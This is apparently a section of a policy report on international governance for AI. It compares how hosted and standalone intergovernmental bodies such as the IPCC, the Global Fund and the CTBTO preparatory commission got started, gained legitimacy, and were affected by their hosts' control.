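| International Atomic Energy Agency | October 1956, statute approved | October 1957 | Taken on during a preparatory phase | First safeguards, 1959 | July 1957 |
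| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | January 1993, signature | February 1993, as a preparatory commission | Provisional secretariat, 1993 | Inspections, 1997 | April 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban organisation | September 1996, signature | November 1996, as a preparatory commission | Provisional secretariat, 1997 | Monitoring data, before entry into force | Preparatory commission only |
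| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | October 2014, memorandum | January 2016 | Interim secretariat in Beijing | First loans approved, June 2016 | December 2015 |

Hosted and standalone bodies overlap in how long they take to hold their first governing meeting. The IPCC, which is hosted, took eighteen months, longer than the standalone Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, also standalone, met within four weeks of the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

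The hosted bodies generally produced their first output sooner. Three of the four produced something within a year, while none of the standalone bodies produced anything in less than twenty months. The fourth hosted body, the IPCC, took more than three years, but its product was a large scientific assessment by experts from many countries.

The atomic energy agency shows how much the choice of starting date matters. Its statute entered into force nine months after a UN conference approved it in 1956, faster than most of the treaties in KEI's table. But President Eisenhower had proposed the agency in a speech in December 1953, more than three and a half years before it came into legal existence.

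This history matters for AI because several campaigners have drafted treaties that would create an international AI agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, contrasts them with the argument that ratification is infeasible in the short to medium term and that governments should work through existing institutions. The table partly supports that argument, but governments have found ways to let a treaty body start work before ratification is complete.

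### Preparatory commissions

States that sign a treaty creating an organisation usually form a preparatory commission. This temporary body has a budget and staff, and it prepares the permanent organisation while governments ratify the treaty.

When governments signed the chemical weapons treaty in Paris on 13 January 1993, they also approved a text establishing a preparatory commission. The commission opened its first session in The Hague on 8 February and set up a provisional technical secretariat, according to Stock's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty entered into force more than four years later, in April 1997. The OPCW's *Preparatory Commission* collects the commission's documents from those years of groundwork. Inspections began within months of entry into force, which would hardly have been possible if recruitment had started only then.

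The extreme case is the nuclear test ban treaty, which cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years after the signing, some of them still have not. The treaty's commission was set up on 19 November 1996, according to the World Economic Forum's *Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization*, and has been preparing for the treaty ever since. States become members by signing the treaty, as the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains, so they can join the work without waiting for their parliaments.

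The commission's task is to build 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, often in remote places, and to run a data centre provisionally. Its stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when the organisation was formally still being set up. Members fund the commission under the treaty's funding rules, with adjustments. Under the text in the UN General Assembly's collection of resolutions, the commission seeks consensus, and if a vote becomes necessary, the chairman must delay it for 24 hours while trying to find agreement.

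Such a commission can prepare for on-site inspections, but nobody can carry one out under the treaty until it enters into force. This is a serious gap for an organisation whose value depends on going into places that governments would prefer to keep closed.

A preparatory commission lets work begin before a treaty is ratified, but it still has to find offices, hire people and write staff rules. A host already has offices, staff and staff rules, but it cannot give a new body binding powers that governments have not yet agreed to. Governments can get both advantages, as the IEA's founders did when they applied their treaty provisionally and put the agency inside the OECD.

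### How much of the speed comes from hosting

Hosted bodies often have easier work. The FSB and the IPCC mainly produce documents, so they needed experts, meetings and a small office. Among standalone bodies, the chemical weapons organisation needed trained inspectors, and the test ban commission had to build a worldwide network of instruments. A host's administrative support could have done little to speed up that work.

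The IEA is the best evidence that a hosted body can start quickly with a demanding mandate. Its members promised to hold emergency reserves equal to sixty days of net oil imports, and they gave the secretariat the unusual power to trigger the oil-sharing system. But those members were rich countries that had just been through an embargo and would probably have hurried under any arrangement. They also had a reason for hosting that had little to do with speed, since they feared a wholly new organisation would look like a confrontation with the oil producers.

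Money and political backing also explain a good deal of the difference in speed. The Global Fund had 1.9 billion dollars in pledges when its board first met. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank had no host, but China proposed it, housed its interim secretariat and subscribed about 30% of its capital. The bank went from a memorandum to legal existence in fourteen months. A sponsor that can pay for offices and salaries from the first day provides much of what a host would.

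Several hosted bodies also built on earlier work. The FSB's two months cover only the enlargement of the existing Forum. The IPCC also had a predecessor, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which achieved little despite the backing of three established organisations. The WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the six-member group in July 1986, less than a year after a conference in Villach, Austria, had recommended one. Bert Bolin, one of its members, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle" (Agrawala 1997, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*). Its main workshops depended on a grant from a private foundation, and it last met in 1990.

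Speed also depends on whether the existing organisation wants the new body. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) contrasts the IEA with UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS. OECD officials wanted the IEA and did not expect to lose work to it. They told governments that building on an existing organisation would be faster, which was probably true, though they had an interest in saying so. For UNAIDS, donor countries demanded in 1993 that a single body replace the separate AIDS programmes of six international organisations, including WHO and the World Bank. All six opposed it. Donors threatened to cut their funding, then won their cooperation by letting them design the new body. UNAIDS was in place by 1996, after about three years, compared with eleven months for the IEA.

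The same study took a random sample of 180 intergovernmental organisations from the 2007–08 edition of a standard yearbook and classified how each one began. States created about 65 of them alone. Staff of an existing organisation helped with the rest, about 64% of the sample. In about 80 cases they provided support services for the negotiations, and in about 35 they had a real part in the design. Unclear cases were counted as support services, so the figure of 35 is probably too low.

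The study also rated how much specialised knowledge each organisation needed. Those that states founded alone tended to be political forums, while the staff of existing organisations had more say in designing technical ones. This complicates any comparison of speed. If existing organisations mostly help design bodies with difficult technical work, a simple average could make their help look slower than it is. The average could make hosting look faster than it is if governments turn to a host mainly when they want a small office that writes reports.

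The study explains who designs international organisations, but it does not show which started fastest. Helping to design an organisation is also different from hosting its secretariat. The study's example of strong staff involvement is the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which shows that such involvement can be a poor guide to later success. Because the sample comes from organisations that existed in 2008, it omits bodies that governments announced but that never started work. A proper test of hosting would include those failures and compare bodies with similar tasks, budgets and sponsors.

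Until someone runs that test, the individual histories support only a rough estimate. WHO's immunities covered the Global Fund's staff for the 31 months between the services agreement and the Swiss headquarters agreement. The Fund could have operated without them, so it saved less time than that, probably some months of recruitment and administrative work. Having contracts approved twice then delayed it by some weeks. A hosted body could easily start work two years or more sooner than a treaty body that waits for ratification, but probably only months sooner than one that has a preparatory commission and a generous sponsor.

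Hosting can also postpone work. The Global Fund still had to negotiate its own headquarters agreement while running a large grant programme. Similarly, some of the informal networks that Daugirdas and Linos studied later discussed or planned their conversion into full international organisations.

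## Legitimacy: what the IPCC gained from its hosts and what it had to earn

The WMO and UNEP sponsored both the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and, two years later, the IPCC. Governments took little notice of the advisory group, but they used the IPCC's first assessment as the scientific basis for a climate treaty. The sponsors' reputations cannot account for the difference, because both bodies had their backing.

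Lent legitimacy is the reputation that a body borrows from its host. It is most useful at the start, and the body could lose much of it by leaving the host. Earned legitimacy comes from who has a seat when the body makes decisions, and from how it chooses authors, checks drafts and corrects mistakes. Even good membership rules and careful procedure do not guarantee acceptance, because a government may be unable to afford to fill its seat, or may distrust a well-reviewed report because none of its own scientists worked on it.

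### The same sponsors, three times

In 1985 the WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought scientists to Villach, Austria. Most were from rich countries, and all attended in a personal capacity. They agreed that warming in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed any in human history. As Agrawala recounts, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped negotiate a convention on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action. The scientific case was probably at least as strong as it had been for ozone. But the US Department of Energy refused to accept the Villach report as grounds for a convention because it was "not prepared by government officials".

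The three sponsors then each named two experts to the advisory group. The experts had excellent credentials, but the group lacked money and a defined set of questions, and it did not have to report to its sponsors' governing bodies, let alone to national governments. One observer compared the six experts to private consultants for the heads of the three organisations.

The members were also busy, and several had little control over the workshops that met in the group's name in 1987. Participants proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, which Agrawala regards as a value judgement that scientists were not qualified to make. By the time the Stockholm Environment Institute published the workshops' results in 1990, the IPCC's first assessment had overshadowed them.

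The IPCC began with decisions by governments. In May 1987 the WMO's congress of member states asked for further work on greenhouse gases. About a week later the WMO's Executive Council told its Secretary-General to work with UNEP to set up an "intergovernmental mechanism" for scientific assessment. UNEP's governing body soon welcomed the plan. In March 1988 the Secretary-General, Godwin Obasi, wrote to governments asking whether they wanted to take part. The panel first met that November, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in December, in a resolution that Malta proposed. The panel finished its first assessment in August 1990, and governments began negotiating a convention the following February.

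These three efforts make a useful comparison, but they differed in more than their membership. The IPCC had a trust fund, a broad mandate and American support. Its first meeting also came after the hot summer of 1988 and a large conference in Toronto that called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Those events may explain some of the attention the panel received, but they cannot explain why the WMO created it, since the WMO's council had voted a year earlier.

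More money might have improved the advisory group's workshops, but its reports would still have come from six people whom no government had appointed. A lack of funding therefore does not fully explain the group's failure. The Villach meeting of 1985 drew on about three years of research that UNEP had paid for, and it still faced the Department of Energy's objection.

### Why governments became the members

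No large scientific assessment before the IPCC had states as its members. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, calls this choice novel and risky, because many people believed, and still believe, that science has more influence when it stays separate from politics.

The idea came largely from a disagreement in Washington. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published an assessment that described potentially catastrophic warming, while the National Research Council, which advises the government, recommended waiting for better evidence. When an inter-agency board discussed Tolba's letter in 1986, the White House thought the science was too weak to justify expensive measures. The EPA and the State Department were open to a convention but wanted governments to help resolve the disputed science first.

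The Department of Energy had its own reasons for wanting officials involved. It had been running a climate assessment that competed with the Villach meetings for many of the same scientists, and it had little success promoting that work there. All these agencies could accept an intergovernmental assessment because it gave more time to those who wanted delay and also made an eventual treaty more likely.

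The same bargaining affected the choice of hosts. The WMO was the natural sponsor for the physical science but knew less about policy responses, which was a reason to include UNEP. American officials were wary of UNEP's director, Tolba, who had dominated the ozone negotiations and alienated some of their allies in Latin America. According to Agrawala, they wanted to stop him from running climate policy in the same way, so they proposed a joint panel. Joint sponsorship was therefore partly a way to limit Tolba's control, although it now looks like a double endorsement by the UN system.

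Skodvin thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over any decision to act on climate change. Before 1991 there was no separate political forum for negotiating a climate treaty. The IPCC's working group on responses also covered legal questions, and an American official chaired it. The United States reportedly used the chairmanship to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that there was no urgent need for more.

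Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who first chaired the treaty negotiations, gave a more favourable account. He told Agrawala that the panel had taught many government officials about climate change and made them readier to negotiate. He thought the 1992 convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. Ripert was not a scientist defending his own field, but he had chaired an IPCC committee and led the negotiations he was assessing, so he was not neutral either.

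Both accounts can be true, since one concerns the motives of some American officials and the other the results. If the White House hoped to use the panel to prevent a treaty, it failed within four years. Control was hard to keep because many agencies and governments with different aims had helped design the panel. Agrawala suggests this may have led them all to accept an independent scientist, Bert Bolin of Sweden, as chair.

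How the American agencies drafted their plan is still poorly documented. The United States never formally sent it to the WMO, partly because the US representative there opposed the idea. The WMO, which had followed the drafting closely, discussed the proposal with UNEP and circulated a slightly modified version itself. This was probably the most valuable use of the WMO's name, because governments that would have been suspicious of an American plan received an invitation from a UN agency they already belonged to.

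### What the hosts supplied

The hosts also provided the IPCC with staff before its first meeting. N. Sundararaman, an American scientist on loan to the WMO, helped draft the council's resolution and became the panel's Secretary in May 1988, six months before the first session. He had worked on a broad American climate assessment in the early 1970s and pressed for the IPCC to be equally broad. The two agencies formalised the secretariat in a 1989 memorandum.

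The trust fund probably did more for the panel's legitimacy than the Geneva office did. In 1989 the IPCC spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by 80 experts from developing countries. By the mid-1990s such travel made up almost half of the fund's annual spending. The hosts' administrative help made it easier to bring in people who had reason to distrust the hosts' earlier efforts.

Relying on existing channels also had a disadvantage. In many developing countries, a single specialised agency, such as the meteorological department, handled the IPCC's letters. According to Agrawala, these agencies were often bad at passing them on to the ministries of energy, transport or environment. This limited both the choice of authors and the spread of the results. The WMO's ties to weather services probably contributed to this, although a new secretariat writing to foreign ministries might have done no better.

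### Winning over developing countries

Bolin explained the case for wide membership to a sceptical colleague, the climatologist Stephen Schneider. He said that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?"

The WMO's invitation had been more cautious. Obasi wanted the panel to include major emitters, scientific expertise and a fair geographic balance, but to stay small enough to function. At its first session the IPCC planned a small core membership for each working group, but it soon dropped the idea so that more developing countries could join. Only 14 non-OECD countries attended the first session, compared with 48 at the 1990 session that approved the first assessment and 98 in 1995.

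Governments' trust in the IPCC grew more slowly than their attendance. In 1989 the heads of the WMO and UNEP set up a small task force on a climate convention, with three experts from the IPCC. They hoped to keep the talks technical and away from the General Assembly, as Tolba had done with ozone. Many African countries supported the IPCC, but Brazil and Mexico distrusted both the panel and the task force. They argued that climate policy was closely tied to economic development, so a political body should handle it, and the United States eventually agreed. In 1990 the General Assembly took over the negotiations and gave them to a separate committee. Support from two UN agencies and an endorsement from the General Assembly had not persuaded these governments to negotiate within the IPCC.

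The panel responded by requiring, from 1993, that every chapter have at least one lead author from a developing country and that each working group have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Roberto Acosta-Moreno, a senior IPCC author from Cuba, said the work had helped train more than 50 Cuban scientists. But he thought Cuba had gained because it already had trained people the IPCC could use, which poorer countries often lacked. The assessments also continued to generalise from data gathered in a few rich countries. A rule about authors could not supply the missing data, and the IPCC, which then had fewer than eight professional staff, does no research of its own.

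### Writing the rules of review

The hosts supplied no review rules. Nobody discussed peer review in the negotiations before the IPCC's creation or at its first session. In February 1990, with the first assessment nearly complete, the panel's bureau of elected officers let the groups on science and impacts choose their own form of review. It set no requirement for the group on policy responses, which consisted mostly of lawyers and negotiators.

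This informality ended once the reports began to affect treaty negotiations. Lobbyists for the American fossil fuel industry and oil-exporting countries started to examine how the IPCC reached its conclusions. In June 1993 governments adopted common rules. Outside experts would review the first draft, and governments would join them for the second. Governments would also approve each summary for policymakers line by line. For the second assessment, the impacts report alone had about 700 expert reviewers from 58 countries.

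Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown a summary later. It also produces cautious wording and some very long meetings. A British diplomat recalled that the 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates gathered on the podium shouting at one another. Agrawala suggested letting a large majority approve the summaries, so that one or two governments could not hold up approval.

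In 1995 a chapter on the social costs of climate change valued a human life at 1.5 million dollars in OECD countries and 150,000 dollars in developing ones. The IPCC's new rules required review but let authors decide how to respond to comments. That July governments refused to approve the working group's report, the first time this had happened. Their refusal probably protected the panel's standing in developing countries better than any statement from the WMO could have, but it came very late in the process. The IPCC later appointed review editors to check how authors dealt with comments.

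### The review of 2010

The rules still did not cover errors in published reports. The IPCC's fourth assessment, of 2007, stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim with no sound scientific basis. The panel responded slowly when critics publicised the error. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. An inquiry by the WMO and UNEP would have convinced few critics, because the two agencies had founded the panel. The IPCC again needed to rely on another organisation's reputation, this time one less involved in its work.

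The council's review, published that August, found the assessment process successful overall but recommended changes to how the panel was run. The full panel met only about once a year, and nobody had clear authority to act for it between sessions.

| Recommendation on governance | What governments did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between sessions, including some people from outside the IPCC | Created a committee in 2011, but filled it with the panel's own office-holders |
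| An elected executive director, a senior scientist, to lead the secretariat | Kept the post of Secretary |
| A limit of one assessment cycle for the chair and the working groups' co-chairs | Made a single term the normal limit |
| A strict policy on conflicts of interest | Adopted a policy in 2011 |
| A quicker and clearer response to errors | Adopted an error protocol in 2011 |

The proposal for an executive director would have taken the most control from the hosts, because the WMO and UNEP choose the Secretary. In June 2012 the IPCC secretariat presented the two agencies' memorandum to governments as part of the "remaining issues" from the review. The IPCC kept the post of Secretary, but this does not prove that the hosts blocked the change, since governments may have had their own doubts about a more powerful official.

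The reforms are still in use. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) reports that the conflict-of-interest committee examined the office-holders' latest declarations and found no problems. At the same session, in March 2026, India complained that the executive committee had disregarded its proposals. Some of this friction was predictable, because a committee that can act between sessions will sometimes act without every member's agreement.

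### Money and membership since 2025

The United States did more than any other country to create the IPCC, and its government has now decided to leave. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials away from the panel's session in Hangzhou. In a memorandum of January 2026, President Trump ordered US withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC. The memorandum listed the panel among non-UN organisations and named neither of its hosts. Being hosted by two UN agencies did not protect the IPCC, and the United States could leave the panel while remaining in both agencies.

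The effect on formal membership is less clear. The IPCC is open to any member of the UN or the WMO, and Templeton and Wilkins still counted 195 members in March 2026. An American scientist, Kate Calvin, was still co-chair of the working group on reducing emissions, so a government can stop attending and paying without removing its scientists from the work.

The financial damage is easier to see, though the US is not the only cause. Spending from the trust fund already exceeded contributions in 2024, before the US administration changed. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) gives a shortfall of 1.7 million Swiss francs for 2025. Governments noted "with concern" that voluntary contributions were falling at an accelerating rate.

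At that session, in October 2025, the WMO asked the trust fund for another 300,000 francs a year to cover part of the administrative support it had previously given free. Switzerland questioned a 300% rise in the cost of the WMO's support between 2025 and 2026, and governments put off a decision for a year. The sum was modest, but the request came when the panel could least afford it. The FSB's host pays nearly all of the FSB's costs, while the IPCC's hosts themselves rely on governments for money and can pass their financial difficulties on to the panel.

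By March 2026 the secretariat expected the fund to run out of cash by the end of 2028 if nothing changed. The most drastic of the possible cuts it described were moving all meetings online and suspending several activities. Senior officials of both hosts appealed for more money. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to raise its own by 150%, while Britain was reviewing what it gave. The Netherlands suggested using the UN's scale of assessments, which takes account of what each country can pay, as a guide to contributions. That would make the fund's income more predictable only if governments paid.

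A dispute among member governments then became a more immediate threat than the shortage of cash. They disagree about whether the three main reports of the current assessment should appear in time for the 2028 global stocktake, a formal review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Small island states such as Vanuatu and Palau want the reports by then, while India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want more time for some of them. The countries that want more time argue that less than three years would be an unprecedentedly short time to work on the reports, and that aligning them with the stocktake would politicise the science (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

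Both sides say they are defending developing countries. Kenya called a realistic timetable "a great equalizer", because small teams of officials struggle to review several long reports in a row. The scientists who lead the working groups replied that a longer process would drive away authors with few resources. In October 2025 the WMO's Secretary-General, Celeste Saulo, urged governments to agree a timetable that served the stocktake, but they did not. A host can hold the meeting and state its preference, but it has no vote to break a deadlock.

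In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time to agree on the timetable. They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the panel with a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. The two disputes had become linked because some countries thought particular budgets favoured particular timetables. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that the secretariat could not spend even the money it had without an approved budget. Consensus helps make the IPCC's reports acceptable to governments, but here it let a few governments threaten the production of those reports.

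The panel met again online in early December and agreed a partial budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session reports that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called this a "severe compromise". The timetable remains undecided. The hosts had kept the secretariat open and able to call the meeting, but the governments had to settle the budget themselves.

More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to take part online. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries had been able to do so. France had suggested in March that virtual meetings could save money, and the IPCC may need more of them because its trust fund is in deficit. Part of the savings would come from spending less on travel, which the fund has paid for since 1989 so that developing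 countries can attend in person.

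## Control: how a host's rules and priorities reach the hosted body

The WMO and UNEP could not make governments agree on the IPCC's timetable or budget. A host usually has more influence over the staff who prepare a body's meetings and papers, and it can use that influence without a vote.

A host's influence over a hosted body can cause two problems. Administrative drag is the delay and extra work that the host's procedures cause without changing what the body decides. Host capture is a change in those decisions in the host's favour. The same rule can produce either. For example, a host that must approve every appointment may cause drag by taking three months over each one, or capture by rejecting candidates who have criticised it. More staff or better software can reduce drag, but a body can guard against capture only by limiting the host's powers or making their use visible.

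| Channel | What the host contributes | What may change in the hosted body | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and appraisal | Contracts, staff rules, performance reviews | Staff avoid work that could hurt their careers with the host | Look for poor appraisals or lost contracts after disputes with the host |
| Money and payroll | Funding or bills, salary payments | Projects shrink, or the board loses track of spending | Compare payments with staff lists, and budget cuts with recent disputes |
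| Procurement and computer systems | Approval steps, software | Contracts and payments arrive late, or go to suppliers the host prefers | Record dates and compare them with those of the host's own departments |
| Audit and investigation | Investigators, rules of conduct | Managers correct faults, or come under pressure to please the host | Ask who started the inquiry, set its limits and saw the report |
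| Agenda and publications | Comments on drafts, press staff | Topics or findings disappear | Compare drafts from before and after the host's comments |
| Threat of ending the arrangement | Formal notice, or hints of it | The body drops plans the host dislikes | Look for plans that vanish without any member objecting |

### Employment and appraisal

By early 2007 about 250 people worked for the Global Fund on WHO contracts. The Global Fund's *Report of the Finance and Audit Committee* (2007) described a "dual governance" problem, in which the Fund's board could not govern another organisation's staff. The board's authority over the executive director, who was also a WHO employee, was uncertain too. The board had considered closer integration with the UN, but that might have made the Fund answerable to UN bodies as well. In November 2006 it decided that the Fund would employ its own staff instead.

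WHO's employment rules also did not suit how the Global Fund wanted to hire and pay staff. A paper attached to the committee's report described UN personnel systems as built for people who join young and stay for many years. The Global Fund wanted to recruit quickly from companies, charities and governments, and was interested in performance pay. The committee was still willing to keep UN pay scales if this let staff stay in the UN pension scheme, so it apparently cared more about who had authority over the staff than about how much they earned.

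Many of the Fund's staff did not want to leave WHO. When their elected council held workshops in February 2007, very few participants thought separation would benefit the Fund. As WHO employees, they carried a UN travel document that made visas easier to get and showed they were immune from arrest in more than 100 countries. Staff who value a host's protection this much have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if their board wants something else.

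Governments on the IPCC had a similar problem with their two most senior staff, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. They had agreed to review how the panel might take part in decisions on recruitment, appraisal, contract renewal and limits on length of service. In June 2012 the IPCC asked its Chair to continue giving "input" on the hiring, annual job plans and appraisals of both officials. It added help from a small group drawn from the executive committee and defined the process more clearly, but the process still had to follow the staff procedures of the WMO and UNEP.

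The request did not cover contract renewal or length of service. The Chair could therefore help describe the Secretary's job and comment on the results, but the two agencies still decided whether the Secretary stayed. The decision also provided no remedy if the agencies ignored the Chair's advice. Governments could have complained, since most of them also belong to the WMO, but only if they had learned that the advice was ignored. Personnel files are normally confidential, so this channel is one of the hardest to check from outside.

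### Money and payroll

Ernst & Young, which audited the Global Fund's 2006 accounts, could not reconcile the salaries WHO paid each month with the Fund's own staff records. WHO's payroll system did not produce a suitable breakdown for the Fund's staff alone. The auditors recommended finding a solution, and the finance committee agreed.

The auditors still gave the accounts a clean opinion and reported no weakness serious enough to risk a material error. But WHO's own processes were outside the scope of their audit, so the board had to rely on WHO's controls for part of the payroll.

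This was drag, but the same gap could have hidden something worse, such as a host charging a body for people who were working on the host's own projects. The first sign of that might be a payroll that did not match the staff list. Nobody found that WHO had done this, but a monthly list of names, posts and payments would have let the Fund's accountants rule it out.

A host can also put pressure on a body through its prices. In 2006 WHO told the finance committee that its charges left out many services and that the bill could reach about 5 million dollars a year if the arrangement continued. The charge for 2007 was 1.9 million. Even the higher figure was less than 7% of the 75.9 million dollars the Fund spent on operations in 2006, so WHO had little financial leverage over it. The FSB, whose host covers 98% of its direct costs, would find such pressure much harder to resist.

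### Procurement and computer systems

At the end of June 2008, six months before the Global Fund was due to leave, WHO introduced a new computer system for its finances, personnel and purchasing. The Fund had to adopt it because WHO could not keep the old systems running until the end of the year. The change froze contracts and spending for several months. According to the Global Fund's inspector general, WHO failed to pay some staff their salaries or travel costs. Emergency advances helped them but created more work for the personnel and travel teams. Some employees and suppliers were still waiting for money three months after the freeze began, and the inspector general thought the late payments were damaging the Fund's reputation.

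WHO was replacing its systems across the whole organisation, so the disruption was not aimed at the Fund. But the project also reduced the Fund's freedom. WHO had allowed it many exceptions to the standard rules. By early 2007 WHO was no longer willing or able to allow as many, partly because of the new system and partly because the Fund had grown well beyond its expected size. WHO's governing board was also taking more interest in such arrangements. The new system would class the Fund as a satellite office that followed WHO's administrative policies, although the Fund had its own board and legal personality.

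A host can turn a neutral rule into a bargaining tool by granting exceptions to a cooperative secretariat and refusing them to a difficult one. To notice this, the hosted body would need a record of the exceptions it had requested, the host's answers and any dispute at the time.

The Global Fund's agreement with WHO set no standards for how quickly WHO should fill posts, renew contracts or arrange travel, and the inspector general found no historical figures for how long these tasks had taken. The Fund would therefore struggle to tell whether its services had improved after it left WHO. One of the few measurements from the hosted years comes from American auditors, who reported eight-week contract delays in 2003.

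The Fund caused some of the hiring delay itself. In 2006 its secretariat spent $14.2 million less than planned, mainly because new staff started later than the budget had assumed. The finance committee reported that strengthening the human resources team had since shortened the hiring process. The Fund was still under WHO's rules at the time, so those rules cannot have been the only obstacle.

### Audit and investigation

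In July 2005 Bernard Rivers, the head of Aidspan, a charity that publishes a newsletter about the Global Fund, sent the Fund's leaders a confidential letter alleging mismanagement. The allegations concerned contracts, recruitment, a family member's involvement, and staff turnover and culture. The Fund had not yet set up its own inspector general's office, so its chair, its vice-chair and Richard Feachem, its executive director, asked WHO's internal oversight office to investigate.

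WHO was invited to investigate, but its director of oversight, Kenneth Langford, then controlled both the work and the content of the report. He hired the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to help, after two other firms declined because of actual or perceived conflicts of interest. The inquiry also covered more than Feachem had described. Feachem told the board that the chair and vice-chair had given the question of turnover and culture to his deputy, but Langford's statement, which Aidspan published alongside Feachem's, listed it among the areas under investigation. The leaders' letter entitled Langford to examine any related issue, but a host's investigator with terms that broad can go far beyond the original complaint.

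*Investigation of the Global Fund* (Rivers, 2005) reports that the board found no evidence of fraud or misuse of funds, but concluded that the secretariat had broken both the Fund's rules and WHO's. The board's ethics committee found that staff had bypassed contracting procedures "for the sake of speed and convenience". Rivers had made the original complaint, so he was not neutral, but he was quoting the board and the committee.

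These findings complicate the case against WHO's procedures. Some of the steps that slowed the secretariat were meant to prevent conflicts of interest, and a standalone fund would have needed similar steps. The published findings do not suggest that WHO used the investigation to change the Fund's policies, but outsiders cannot check this properly because the board kept the report secret. Members had to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading it and could not keep a copy.

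By March 2007 the Fund's first inspector general had left, and Langford was filling the post temporarily while still a WHO official. He paused recruitment in the office until a permanent successor arrived and hired consultants to propose, among other things, whom the office should report to. He knew the organisation, and the finance committee heard that he worked well with its managers. But he could hardly have investigated a complaint about WHO's services to the Fund without a conflict of interest.

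### Agendas and the threat of ending the arrangement

A host could influence a body's agenda by commenting on drafts, asking staff to postpone a topic or controlling access to the press. There is little evidence of this from the years when WHO hosted the Global Fund. The Fund's board set its own grant policies, and the recorded disputes with WHO were about staff, contracts and administration.

A host's influence on a draft would be easy to miss, because most of its suggestions are harmless and some improve the text. It would be more suspicious if a sentence about the host's failings were cut after the host had read it. The IPCC's secretariat already archives the material behind its reports. Any hosted body could also archive its host's comments and publish them after a year or two.

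A host's power to end the arrangement can affect everything the hosted body does, even if the host never gives formal notice, because staff who expect trouble may drop a plan before anyone objects. WHO put milder pressure on the Global Fund by warning of higher charges and fewer exceptions. The Fund had enough money to set up its own administration, so the warning gave it another reason to leave, but a smaller body might have given in.

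### Mostly drag

The records from the Global Fund's hosted years show that WHO delayed the Fund's work and that the board lacked authority over its own staff. These were serious problems, but they are different from host capture, which would require evidence that WHO had changed a decision to suit itself. The records contain no such decision.

This conclusion depends partly on who was looking for problems. Auditors and finance committees are more likely to notice late payments and missing records than a proposal that nobody wrote because WHO would have disliked it. Drag also leaves evidence, such as dated invoices and supplier complaints, while successful capture may leave none. The evidence therefore firmly supports a finding of drag but only weakly supports a finding that capture did not happen.

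### Conditions in advance: the loss and damage fund

Governments can also negotiate limits on a host before it starts hosting. They did this for the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which they agreed to create in 2022 to help developing countries deal with harm from climate change. At the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, they invited the World Bank to host the fund's secretariat for an interim period of four years.

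According to Climate Funds Update (2026), developed countries argued that the Bank would get the fund working sooner and attract more money. Developing countries feared that involving the Bank, whose largest shareholders are developed countries, would weaken the fund's accountability to the governments in the UN climate talks. Devex's *Countries clinch loss and damage fund agreement despite US opposition* quotes Angela Rivera Galvis, who represented Colombia in the negotiations, as saying that developing countries had made "a huge concession" in accepting the Bank's involvement. Other objections were the Bank's high fees and its lack of a "climate culture".

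In return, the Bank had to accept eleven conditions, listed in the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage's *Co-Chairs’ proposal on the operationalization of the Fund* (2024). The main ones are below.

| Condition | Position by March 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's board chooses the executive director | The board chose the first director, and the Bank's representative had only an advisory role | Yes |
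| The Bank's immunities cover the fund's secretariat | The hosting agreement provides this | Yes, on paper |
| The fund's founding rules override the Bank's policies "where appropriate" | The Bank's policies still apply to staff, travel and purchasing | Partly |
| The Bank's charges are reasonable | The fund pays the full cost, and the Bank supplied an outside review that supported its policy | Accepted by the board, but not yet tested by an independent assessment |
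| All developing countries can apply directly, including for small community grants | The board had still to agree on long-term rules for access | Too early to tell |
| Organisations other than development banks and UN agencies can run projects | The fund had not made its first grants | Too early to tell |
| Countries outside the Bank can get money without a waiver from its directors | The fund had not made its first grants | Too early to tell |

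The other four conditions require the Bank to respect the fund's founding rules, let the fund set its own eligibility criteria and let it receive money from many sources, and they allow the Bank to invest contributions.

In September 2024 the board of the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage confirmed that the conditions "can be met". The annual conference of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, welcomed this two months later. The board's wording means that the Bank is able to meet the conditions, not that it has met them. The board asked its co-chairs to track progress, according to the fund's *Report of the Co-Chairs*. The co-chairs had proposed starting a full performance review by the board's first meeting of 2027.

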